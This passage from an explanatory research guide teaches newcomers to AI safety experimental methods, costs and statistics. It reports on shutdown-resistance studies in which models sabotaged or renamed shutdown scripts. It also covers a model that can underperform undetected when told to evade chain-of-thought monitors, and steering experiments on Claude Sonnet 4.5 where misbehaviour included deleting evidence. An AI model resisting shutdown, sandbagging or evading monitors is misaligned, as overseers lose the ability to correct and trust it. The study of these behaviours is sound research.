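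Fine-tuning is the first step that changes the model itself. The newcomer collects about a thousand questions that passed her checklist and trains a model to write similar ones from a short prompt. Many of these questions can be winners from best-of-N, which Meta also used to produce training data for Llama 2. The trained model writes good questions on the first attempt, so she no longer has to generate N candidates each time.

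Most of the effort goes into getting the settings right. Perez says the learning rate (how much each update changes the weights), the batch size and the number of passes through the data matter most. He also suggests a way to check whether training has worked at all. The loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that guesses between two answers gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is $-\log(0.5) = 0.69$. With four answers, the loss is 1.39. The trained model's loss on test examples, which it didn't see in training, should be lower than the loss from guessing. If it isn't, something is probably wrong with the settings or the data.

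The check applies when the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, for instance if the newcomer fine-tunes her scorer to sort questions into good and bad. It also assumes that the answers are equally common. If 90% of her examples are good, a model can reach a loss of 0.33 by giving "good" a probability of 0.9 for every question, so 0.33 is the loss to beat. For the model that writes questions, a more useful comparison is its own test loss before fine-tuning.

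Perez also recommends looking at accuracy, because the test loss can get worse while accuracy improves. A few very confident mistakes are enough to cause this. Suppose her scorer gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 90 questions out of 100 and 0.001 on the other ten. Its accuracy is 90%, but its loss is 0.79, which is worse than guessing.

Fine-tuning can also reduce sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes light fine-tuning of Google's Flan-PaLM models on data made from public language tasks. The data taught the models that a statement's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. On questions with no correct answer, the retrained models repeated the user's opinion up to 10% less often. When the user endorsed obviously false sums, the training stopped only the larger models from agreeing. A newcomer who tried the method on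 a small model might have wrongly concluded that the data didn't work.

### Reinforcement learning as a last resort

The final step is reinforcement learning, which trains the model directly on the scorer's ratings. Perez puts it last because the experiments take longer and need more compute and more complicated code. The typical failure is a model that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward, a problem that best-of-N can reveal early.

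Another problem is that a model trained to completion in this way, without a KL penalty, should become deterministic, as Perez notes. It would write the same question 500 times, so the newcomer would need a KL penalty or a reward for variety.

She probably has no reason to go as far as reinforcement learning for 500 questions. It makes more sense if good answers are so rare that she can't collect enough to fine-tune on, or if she is studying its effects.

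### What the order costs in 2026

In his list, published in February 2024, Perez suggested starting with OpenAI's fine-tuning service because it had good default settings, but new customers can no longer use it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 will stop working on 23 October 2026. The choice of models was already narrow. One customer complained on the company's forum, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

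Perez's fallback was to use open models, and this has become much easier. Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open models on the company's own computers. Customers share the computers, which lowers the price, and the same basic commands cover most training methods, including reinforcement learning. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025, with a feature that lets users send test prompts to a model during training (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

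The table estimates the cost of the newcomer's project, assuming 100 tokens (words or parts of words) for each question, 100 for each labelled example, and 500 for the writing or scoring instructions. The writing and scoring costs use the rates on OpenAI's *Pricing* page for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model. The training costs use the Tinker rates that Beam (2026), a cloud company, listed in July for a small model (Qwen3-8B) and a very large one (Kimi K2.6).

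| Step | Work | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 500 questions | $1 |
| 100 labelled examples in the prompt | 500 questions | $11, or $2 with cached input |
| Best-of-8 | 4,000 questions written and scored | $14 |
| Best-of-100 | 50,000 questions written and scored | $173 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 examples of 300 tokens, three passes | $0.40 (small model) to $4 (large) |
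| Reinforcement learning | 51,200 questions written, scored and trained on | $75 (small) to $170 (large), plus a charge for reading prompts |

Fine-tuning now costs less than the best-of-N sampling that comes before it on Perez's list, and reinforcement learning costs about as much as best-of-100. Saving money is no longer a good reason to follow the order, but saving the researcher's time still is, because she can run best-of-N in an afternoon with almost no adjustment of settings. Thinking Machines cautions that good results from training "requires getting many details right", and publishes a library of worked methods for that reason. Coding agents can write much of the complicated code that put Perez off reinforcement learning, but a newcomer still has to notice when the reward is wrong.

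Moving from prompting to fine-tuning now often means changing models, because the newcomer can prompt the strongest models but can only train open ones, which may be weaker. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Thinking Machines presents its own open model, Inkling, as a good base for customisation and doesn't claim it is the strongest available. If her questions get worse after fine-tuning, the cause could be the training or the weaker model. She can tell these apart by also running the prompting steps on the open model as a baseline.

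### Reasoning models, long prompts and agents

One trick from the first step has largely disappeared. In 2022, researchers found that adding the words "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved models' answers to maths problems. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length without being told to. A researcher who uses a reasoning model benefits from that training at the first step, but she pays for the reasoning in every sample. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each question, best-of-100 would cost the newcomer another $600.

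Steps two and three have nearly merged, because a model that accepts a million tokens could take all 1,817 factual questions behind SycophancyEval in one prompt. Where a dataset exists, she can go straight to using all of it. She still needs hand-written examples for a task with no data. They can also be faster, since Perez suggests cutting run time with a very short prompt, a few well-chosen examples and a larger N. Very long prompts cost more because OpenAI doubles its price per input token for them.

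Best-of-N is harder with agents, which use tools over many steps. Kimi K2 can make up to 300 tool calls in one task, according to SiliconANGLE, so best-of-8 could take 2,400 calls to produce a single result. The method also needs a simulated environment, because discarding an agent's attempt doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Training may therefore be worth trying earlier with agents than Perez's order suggests, and hosted services make it more practical. VentureBeat reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used one such service, Tinker, to train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on long AI control tasks, which are about keeping untrustworthy models from doing harm. Eric Gan, the researcher, thought he probably wouldn't have attempted the project without Tinker. This is an early user's success story from coverage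 of the product's launch, and there may be failures that nobody reported.

### Prompting as a science

Perez treats prompting as a quick first attempt at getting a model to do something. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that it is also a scientific method, comparable to the study of animal or human behaviour. They distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for the wording that works best for one model and task, from prompt science, which uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what models do. A scientific claim about prompting must be falsifiable, such as the claim that "let's think step by step" improves maths scores.

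By this definition, the newcomer's fifty chat messages are engineering. They would be science if she changed one thing at a time, such as whether the user sounds sure of the wrong answer, and counted how often the model agreed with it.

One of their examples shows why the second kind of work matters. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues used prompts alone to explore an early version of GPT-4 and reported a range of surprising abilities. McCoy and colleagues then varied such prompts systematically, which was enough to find limits to those abilities. The model could decode a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, but had trouble encoding it. It also did much worse with shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, the ones common on the internet.

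Holtzman and Tan also reply to the objection that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers. This makes prompt engineering harder, but they consider it useful to scientists because it shows what influences the model. Another objection is that researchers can keep adjusting a prompt until they get the score they want. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model can't answer anything without a prompt, so researchers can only test the two together, and if a better prompt gives a better result, the combination has that ability.

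Their reply to the second objection works for questions about what a model *can* do, where one success is enough, but not for questions about how often it does something. The newcomer could make almost any model look sycophantic or firm by choosing how the user phrases the mistake, so she needs to settle on the wordings before she sees the results.

They also claim that language models are easier to study than people, partly because models "do not suffer from observer effects". The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are strong evidence against this, since the model behaved worse once Anthropic partly suppressed its recognition of tests. Researchers who study models through prompts have to worry, as psychologists do, about whether their subjects behave differently when tested.

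## Simple methods first when studying a model's internals

Perez warns that his sequence may not suit interpretability. Researchers in that field usually want to explain a behaviour rather than produce one, and they can read and edit a model's activations as well as its text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team offers a rule for this work, which it calls *method minimalism*. A researcher starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and adds complexity or designs something new only after these have failed.

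The team wants people to use the simplest method that works. It would still welcome a complicated one, even one from the ambitious reverse-engineering it gave up, if that method did better on a task that matters.

The team prefers simple methods mainly for practical reasons. Every part added to a method brings another setting to choose, more code and more places for bugs. For example, a steering vector has two main settings, the layer and the strength. Trying ten layers at five strengths takes 50 runs. If a more complex method has two more settings with five values each, the same search takes 1,250 runs. At half an hour a run, that is 26 days instead of 25 hours. The search takes longest on the largest models because each run is slower. Companies are also unlikely to adopt a method that is too complicated to run in production.

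The team's other reason is that interpretability researchers, including its own members, have a strong bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques and can easily build something complicated that loses to a baseline. On new problems, standard methods often work and nobody has properly tried them. The team also lost confidence in sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many components, few of them active at once) because, as Nanda explains, probes and steering vectors beat them whenever researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

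### Why Gemini avoided shutdown

Two of the four starting methods, prompting and reading the chain of thought, don't examine the model's internals. The team used only these two to investigate a worrying result from Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Palisade had found that some models sabotage a shutdown script so they can finish a task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test in which a model on a simulated computer fetches maths problems by running a command and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that running the command again will shut the machine down. If the model lets this happen, it can't submit anything.

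The team counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its very next action was to run the command. It complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes by this strict measure. Most of the other 93% may not have been sabotage, since submitting early or saving results also counted as failures. When the opening message warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining episodes, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

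The researchers then read what Gemini had written just after the notice. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task or avoid losing its work. This suggested that the instructions conflicted and Gemini didn't know which took priority, so the team rewrote the opening message to give shutdown priority over everything else. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 episodes. Compliance stayed at 100% when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and when the shutdown request came only after the task was finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes each.

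Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team expects that a modified setup could bring resistance back. The rewritten message settled which instruction took priority, but it also told Gemini to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to obey by doing nothing, which the strict measure counted as a failure. Part of the final gain may therefore come from defining obedience more clearly rather than from settling the priority.

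Palisade's own follow-up gave a less clear-cut result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that, of the thirteen models Palisade tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told to put shutdown above every other instruction. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than its own. The team also notes Palisade's report that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording. It speculates that models specialised for coding look for puzzles to solve, but it couldn't check because the models are closed.

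A commenter under the DeepMind write-up objected that the explanation misses the worrying part. He argued that capable models will tend to work out that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, and that a researcher can't write a prompt against every such idea. A member of the team replied that Gemini was only protecting its current task, which is no evidence of a general drive to survive. The commenter answered that this kind of reasoning was what worried him. Both accept that Gemini avoided shutdown to finish its work. The quick methods established that in one setting, but they couldn't show what it implies for more capable models with longer tasks.

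The investigation is small enough for a newcomer. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a replication designed to take one week, using Palisade's less strict measure. It leaves open whether someone could bring the resistance back after DeepMind's fix without making the instructions ambiguous again.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

The shutdown study worked because Gemini wrote down its dilemma, which models don't always do. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned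 in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

A mention rate of 25% is good enough for finding hypotheses. If a hint affects ten transcripts and each has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it, a researcher who reads all ten has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention. But she learns little from one transcript with no mention. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the hint had mattered, she should only lower that to 43%. At a mention rate of 2%, she would have an 18% chance of seeing a mention in ten transcripts, and would need to read about 100 to reach 87%.

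Written reasoning may be becoming less reliable for overseeing recent models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) described it as a useful but fragile opportunity for AI oversight. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still presented models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors noticing.

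OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade. The model's system card, a longer safety report, is less reassuring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes a passage from the card in which OpenAI's standard evaluations also show a decrease. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease". OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in its alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

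Later findings are similar. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text, while better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects its models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

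A separate worry is about Astra's architecture. It uses looped Transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning, and were less worried about Astra itself.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of later training. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because a model can depend on its written steps and still leave out incriminating information. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing the two properties separately. Outsiders have little evidence about either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought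 Monitorability* (2026) found that, as of November, no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

In an AISI experiment, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored logs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's card gives neither the number of logs nor a reason for the drop in detection. The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for the actions. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped. A newcomer who uses a model to sort transcripts can check whether the reasoning helps by running the model with and without it and reading the cases where the verdicts differ.

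So reading the chain of thought remains a sensible first step, since it takes minutes and can suggest explanations that the researcher wouldn't have thought of. But she needs to test any explanation it suggests, as the DeepMind team did by rewriting the prompt. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test or a bad intention is also no longer good evidence that the model had neither in mind. To check for those, she needs other tools, and if she has access to the model's activations, the next simplest are probes and steering vectors.

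### Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe turns the score $w \cdot a + b$ into a probability with the logistic function:

$$P(\text{test} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average loss, $-\log p$, over the labelled prompts. The researcher needs labelled prompts and a model whose activations she can read, and she has to choose a layer and position. She doesn't need to change the model, and training the probe takes seconds once she has saved the activations.

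Probes are most likely to mislead because of their training data. If the realistic inboxes are longer than the obvious tests, the probe may just detect length. It can also memorise a small training set. When an activation has $d$ numbers, a linear classifier can fit any labels on up to $d + 1$ examples, barring coincidences such as three points on a line. With 4,096 numbers per position, a probe could therefore sort 1,000 training prompts perfectly even if she had labelled them by tossing a coin. Only its accuracy on new prompts, preferably from a different source, is informative.

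The position at which activations are measured also matters. Anthropic checked whether activations linked to test recognition could predict which transcripts would mention a test. They did so modestly when measured over both the prompt and the response, but those activations could simply reflect a remark the model had already written. The effect was weaker when measured on the prompt alone. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

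A steering vector tests use directly, by changing the activations and watching the behaviour. In its simplest form it needs no labels and only one pair of prompts, instead of two sets to average over:

$$v = a_{+} - a_{-}$$

where $a_+$ and $a_-$ are the activations at the last position of the two prompts. The researcher needs to be able to edit activations while the model runs, and she has to choose the strength $\alpha$. If it is too low nothing happens, and if it is too high the text turns to nonsense.

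With a single pair, $v$ also contains everything else that differs between the prompts, such as their wording. Averaging over many varied pairs cancels some of these differences. Subtracting $v$ shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the model had recognised a test. If it hadn't, the shift might give them values they never normally take. An alternative is to remove only the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, which leaves $a - (a \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

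A good probe and a good steering vector can point in different directions. If the activations for both kinds of prompt follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best probe has weights $w = \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $v$ is now the difference between the two averages. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and test prompts score one point higher on average on the first number and the same on the second. Then $v = (1, 0)$, but $w$ is proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. The probe uses the second number only to cancel noise in the first, so steering along $w$ would change the second number for no reason.

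### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that a steering vector can be both powerful and hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* details the rise in misbehavior from 0% to about 8%. The main test gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong. In one, a company assistant that has been leaking its employer's techniques learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. In over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none.

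Anthropic then tried 14 vectors that might represent test recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder components, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting any of them made the model remark on tests less often, but the effect on its behavior varied.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering |
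| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% figure is the top of a range, and most vectors gave between 0% and 5%. If all 14 had a true rate of 4% and their results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one reached 8%. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength by hand to maximise "observable effects" without garbling the text. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told the DeepMind team that a researcher should tune a vector only to suppress test recognition, not for misbehaviour, which would spoil the result.

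The bigger worry is that the vectors caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Any strong steering might make a model behave badly, so Anthropic also steered with ten random sparse autoencoder components of the same length as its chosen ones. The random components reduced test remarks less and produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the strength of the steering alone does not explain the misbehaviour seen with the chosen components. The control is a looser match for the vectors from prompt pairs, which had different lengths.

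Comparing against random vectors can't rule out that a chosen vector mixes two things. If $v$ is the sum of a direction for "this is a test" and one for "behave ethically", subtracting it removes both, and the model behaves worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Anthropic can't exclude this, but considers it less likely because none of its prompt pairs mention good or bad behaviour. The financial crimes test gives weak further evidence against such mixing. Sonnet 4.5 rarely remarked on being tested there, and steering produced no misconduct, whereas a vector that made the model less ethical might have produced some. The evidence is weak because the scenarios may just have been less likely to elicit misconduct.

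A third possibility is that steering made the model less thoughtful. In the scenario with the leaked techniques, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic considers unusual for misbehaviour without steering. The company suggests that the vector may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or just weakened its reasoning. When steered, the model misbehaved mostly by going along with harmful instructions, not by pursuing its own goals.

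A cleaner check needs a model whose behaviour outside tests the researcher already knows. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a MATS project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. A researcher can compare such a model's steered behaviour with what she trained it to do outside tests, and so see whether the steering vector reveals the hidden behaviour or produces a new one.

Sonnet 4.5 is the DeepMind team's main example of method minimalism, but Anthropic tried both kinds of vector rather than starting with the simple one and stopping when it worked. In longer simulated conversations, one of each kind stood out, the "fake or suspicious content" component and the fictional-or-real pair. The DeepMind team credits the best result to a single pair. If that pair's vector did at least as well as components that took a large network to find, the case supports trying the simpler method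 first. Unlike a prompt pair, though, the components could show Anthropic which concepts had grown stronger during training, and so where to look.

### When to build a new method

Whether a method counts as simple depends on what the researcher already has. The DeepMind team's example is cross-layer transcoders, networks that break a model's computation into more readable parts, from which researchers can draw a graph of what led to an answer. Training them is a large project, but if somebody has already done so for her model and she can produce the graphs easily, she should treat them as a standard tool. When she applies the earlier rule for choosing between a simple method and a large project, she should therefore count only the effort the method would take her now. A newcomer with only a chat window can't run a probe. Even the DeepMind team, which could look inside Gemini, found such methods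 resource-intensive on a model that large.

The team recommends choosing problems where access to a model's internals should help, but being willing to solve them without it. A researcher who picked a problem because she thought only her favourite technique would work should still try the others if they can be applied, since she may have been wrong. For test recognition, the simplest fix would have been to write more realistic test scenarios, but the team thinks this is very hard, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote, so steering was the simplest method left.

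The team thinks new methods become worthwhile once a researcher has a well-motivated task to measure progress on and has found that the standard methods aren't good enough. She should then find out what is wrong with those methods, build a refined version meant to fix it, and test that version against the old methods as baselines. As she keeps improving it, she should watch for gains that hold only on a small set of examples.

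Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed roughly this course in a MATS project that the team supervised. They wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning when the data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. To make the task as hard as possible, they put the cue in every training example and did not allow themselves to change the data. Several ideas failed, including removing the parts of each training update that pointed towards the unwanted concept. Removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning worked, and could prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more generally.

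Some problems aren't ready for either simple or new methods. The DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in future models that reason in vectors instead of readable text. But it doesn't yet know what such models will look like, so it can't design a task to test whether a method works. In cases like this, it usually recommends waiting until there are better models to study.

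## Shortening the time from question to result

A researcher learns little in a month, even from a simple method, if each test takes three days. Besides putting methods in order, Perez therefore advises people who run experiments often, in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, to keep each one under about 16 hours. They can then start a run in the evening, read the results the next morning, decide what to try next and write the code for it by the end of the day.

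### The overnight cycle

If the newcomer starts a run at 6 pm and it takes no more than 16 hours, she has the result by 10 am. She can then get a result every working day, or 20 in four weeks. A 30-hour run that starts at 6 pm on Monday ends at midnight on Tuesday, so she reads it on Wednesday morning and gets only ten results in four weeks. Cutting the run from 30 hours to 16 doubles her pace, but a further cut to 10 hours gains her almost nothing, because she is asleep when it ends. The next gain comes when a run takes two or three hours and she can fit another round into the day. Longer jobs can run over the weekend, which has 64 hours between 6 pm on Friday and 10 am on Monday.

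Perez wants some experiment running nearly all the time. If runs take eight hours or more, he expects researchers to keep their machines busy at least half the time and to prepare the next experiment while the current one runs. He thinks runs over 16 hours are "almost never worth it", except for experiments that can't be redesigned to be shorter and those that need a lot of new code.

### Cutting the run time

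Most of Perez's suggestions reduce either the amount of text a model processes or the time it spends on each piece. Suppose the newcomer compares four versions of her inbox scene on 5,000 prompts each, with 800-token replies. A rented machine that produces 300 tokens a second would take almost 15 hours to generate those 16 million tokens. With 1,000 prompts per version and 200-token replies, it would take 44 minutes.

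She can also shorten the prompt by using fewer, better-chosen examples. If she has told the program to stop at an unusual marker, Perez advises confirming that the model actually produces it, because otherwise the model may write far past the answer every time. Limiting replies to 200 tokens, however, may cut off a reasoning model before it reaches an answer.

For training runs, he suggests *quantization* (storing the weights with fewer digits) and *LoRA* (training a small set of added weights instead of all of them), or fewer passes through the data at a higher learning rate. Before a reinforcement learning run, he tries best-of-N sampling.

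Switching to a smaller model saves the most time, but the result may not carry over to larger ones. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 had different results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They chose models of about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, partly to keep each fine-tuning run under two hours. When they tried one of their best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw a good enough signal out of the larger model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used half-hour training runs on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and their methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Small models are useful for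 discarding bad ideas and choosing what to run at full size, but claims about large models still require a full-size run.

### How many examples are enough

Perez's other major way to save time is to test on 1,000 examples, or even 300, instead of a whole dataset. He calls 1,000 "pretty safe" and wouldn't go below 300. The lower limit comes from his work on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In that work, 300 examples were enough to plot clean trends.

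Whether they are enough for the newcomer depends on the size of the effect she is looking for. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent yes/no answers come out "yes", the 95% interval around that share is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval for a percentage is widest at $p = 0.5$, where it is ±5.7 percentage points with 300 answers and ±3.1 with 1,000. When a researcher compares two conditions, both percentages are noisy, so the interval around the gap is about 1.4 times as wide. With 300 answers in each condition, the gap has to be about 8 points before she can rule out chance at that level. Waiting until the two separate intervals stop overlapping is a common mistake that would require a gap of 11.3 points.

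Even 8 points is optimistic for planning, because if the true gap is exactly 8, about half of such experiments will show a smaller one by chance. The last column of the table gives the true gap she would detect four times out of five.

| Answers per condition | Interval around one percentage | Gap she must observe | True gap she will usually detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 13.9 points | 19.8 points |
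| 300 | ±5.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

So 300 examples are enough to detect a large effect. When Google DeepMind's team added a warning to its shutdown test, Gemini's compliance rose from 7% to 84%, and 20 episodes of each version would have been enough to show the change. Three hundred examples can also show a trend across many models, as in Perez's own plots, because a line through several points averages out some of the noise. They are too few to compare two good methods that differ by 2 points, which takes about 5,000 answers per condition, or to study rare behaviour. If a model lies in one of every 300 replies on average, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 300 contains no lies.

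The newcomer can often learn more from the same 300 questions by asking each one in both conditions and counting the answers that change. Suppose 30 answers change from honest to dishonest and 10 change the other way, a gap of 6.7 points. That gap would be too small to distinguish from noise if she had used different questions for each condition, but here the margin of error is only ±4.1 points because the 260 questions with the same outcome add no noise.

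A researcher can also have fewer independent examples than she thinks. If a script turns 30 scenarios into 300 prompts by changing names and dates, the answers within a scenario will tend to agree, and she may have little more information than 30 prompts would give. Chen and colleagues avoided overcounting by counting the underlying scenarios.

Chen and colleagues' safety check shows how a small sample can miss moderate declines in ability. They rejected any training method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they measured with 300 questions on academic knowledge, 200 maths problems and 200 tests of following instructions. A method passed if the interval around its score overlapped the untrained model's. At these sample sizes, a score could fall by 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten methods they reported, by 9.5 to 12 points for five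 of them, and every one passed. They acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that nothing has changed. Calculating an interval around the difference itself would have reduced the drop needed to fail a method to about 9 or 10 points without any more testing, and would probably have caught some of these drops. The check had to be quick because they ran it on every method the agents submitted, but they could have run a longer one on the ten final methods.

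### Shorter loops while the code is broken

Sixteen hours is a sensible limit for an experiment that works, but debugging calls for much faster answers. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, written at OpenAI, Achiam (2018) advises newcomers to reinforcement learning with neural networks to keep runs under about five minutes while debugging. His examples are toy tasks that run on an ordinary computer, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A bug that takes six attempts to fix would take half an hour of five-minute runs, or six nights at one attempt per night.

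Achiam advises starting with the simplest algorithm, which takes about 80 lines of code, and assuming that a failure is a bug before adjusting any settings. Broken reinforcement learning code usually runs without an error message, but the agent never learns. Code with a serious bug can still succeed on one task, so he tests on more than one before moving to runs of a few hours or a couple of days. A newcomer can likewise send five prompts through her whole script and read every output before leaving it to run overnight.

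In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy's rule is to check each addition before making the next. He predicts how much a new component should help before he tests it, and investigates if the gain isn't about that size. Adding five components at once can be slower than adding them one at a time. If each has a 20% chance of containing a mistake, all five will be right only 33% of the time, and otherwise the researcher has to take them apart again without knowing where to look.

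Several of his checks take minutes and have a known answer. A network trained on as few as two examples should learn them perfectly, and if it can't, there is a bug. A network given blank inputs should do worse than one given the real data, and if it doesn't, the second network isn't learning from its inputs.

Karpathy disagrees with Perez about test sets. He evaluates on the whole set and accepts the extra time because he is looking for mistakes that make a network slightly worse, and 300 examples would hide a loss of 2 points. Perez is usually asking whether an idea works at all. The newcomer will need to do both during one project, and she can use the small set to try out ideas and the full set to check that a change to her code hasn't lowered the scores.

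Schulman focuses less on the length of a run than on keeping track of the results. Through five years of graduate school and two at OpenAI, he kept a notebook with an entry for each day's ideas and experiments. Every week or two he condensed the entries into findings, progress on code and next steps, then checked the previous summary for anything he had failed to follow up. Without such a record, a researcher who gets 20 results a month will forget many of them. He also recommends re-implementing published methods early in a career, partly because feedback is quicker when the researcher already knows what score to expect.

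### Planning around parts that don't work

All this assumes that the researcher is running experiments, but Chan wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* for people who aren't. He describes a newcomer who spends months on a detailed plan and then finds that the components work much less well than expected. If a plan combines four methods from four papers, and each has a 70% chance of working as described in the new setting, the chance that all four do is 24%.

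Chan had made versions of this mistake himself. In late 2016 and early 2017, he spent a month on networks that processed sentences as trees, mostly on implementation details. He thinks he would have dropped the idea much sooner if he had first trained small models on toy tasks where trees ought to help. Later, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he spent several months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. After the project failed, an engineer there found that many of the Bayesian neural network algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often didn't work on toy problems with only four dimensions.

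Chan blames three habits for delays: treating one's only idea as too precious to test, taking published papers on trust, and dreading tedious work. He counts an experiment as contact with reality only if it can show the researcher to be wrong, so writing code alone isn't enough. To reach that point sooner, he suggests using toy examples and, like Steinhardt, substitutes for any component that isn't in doubt. For example, a researcher with a new format for debates between language models could first have people argue in the models' place. In a note added later, Chan credits a commenter, Scott Emmons, with the warning that results on toy examples alone are not enough.

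### What Perez values in a collaborator

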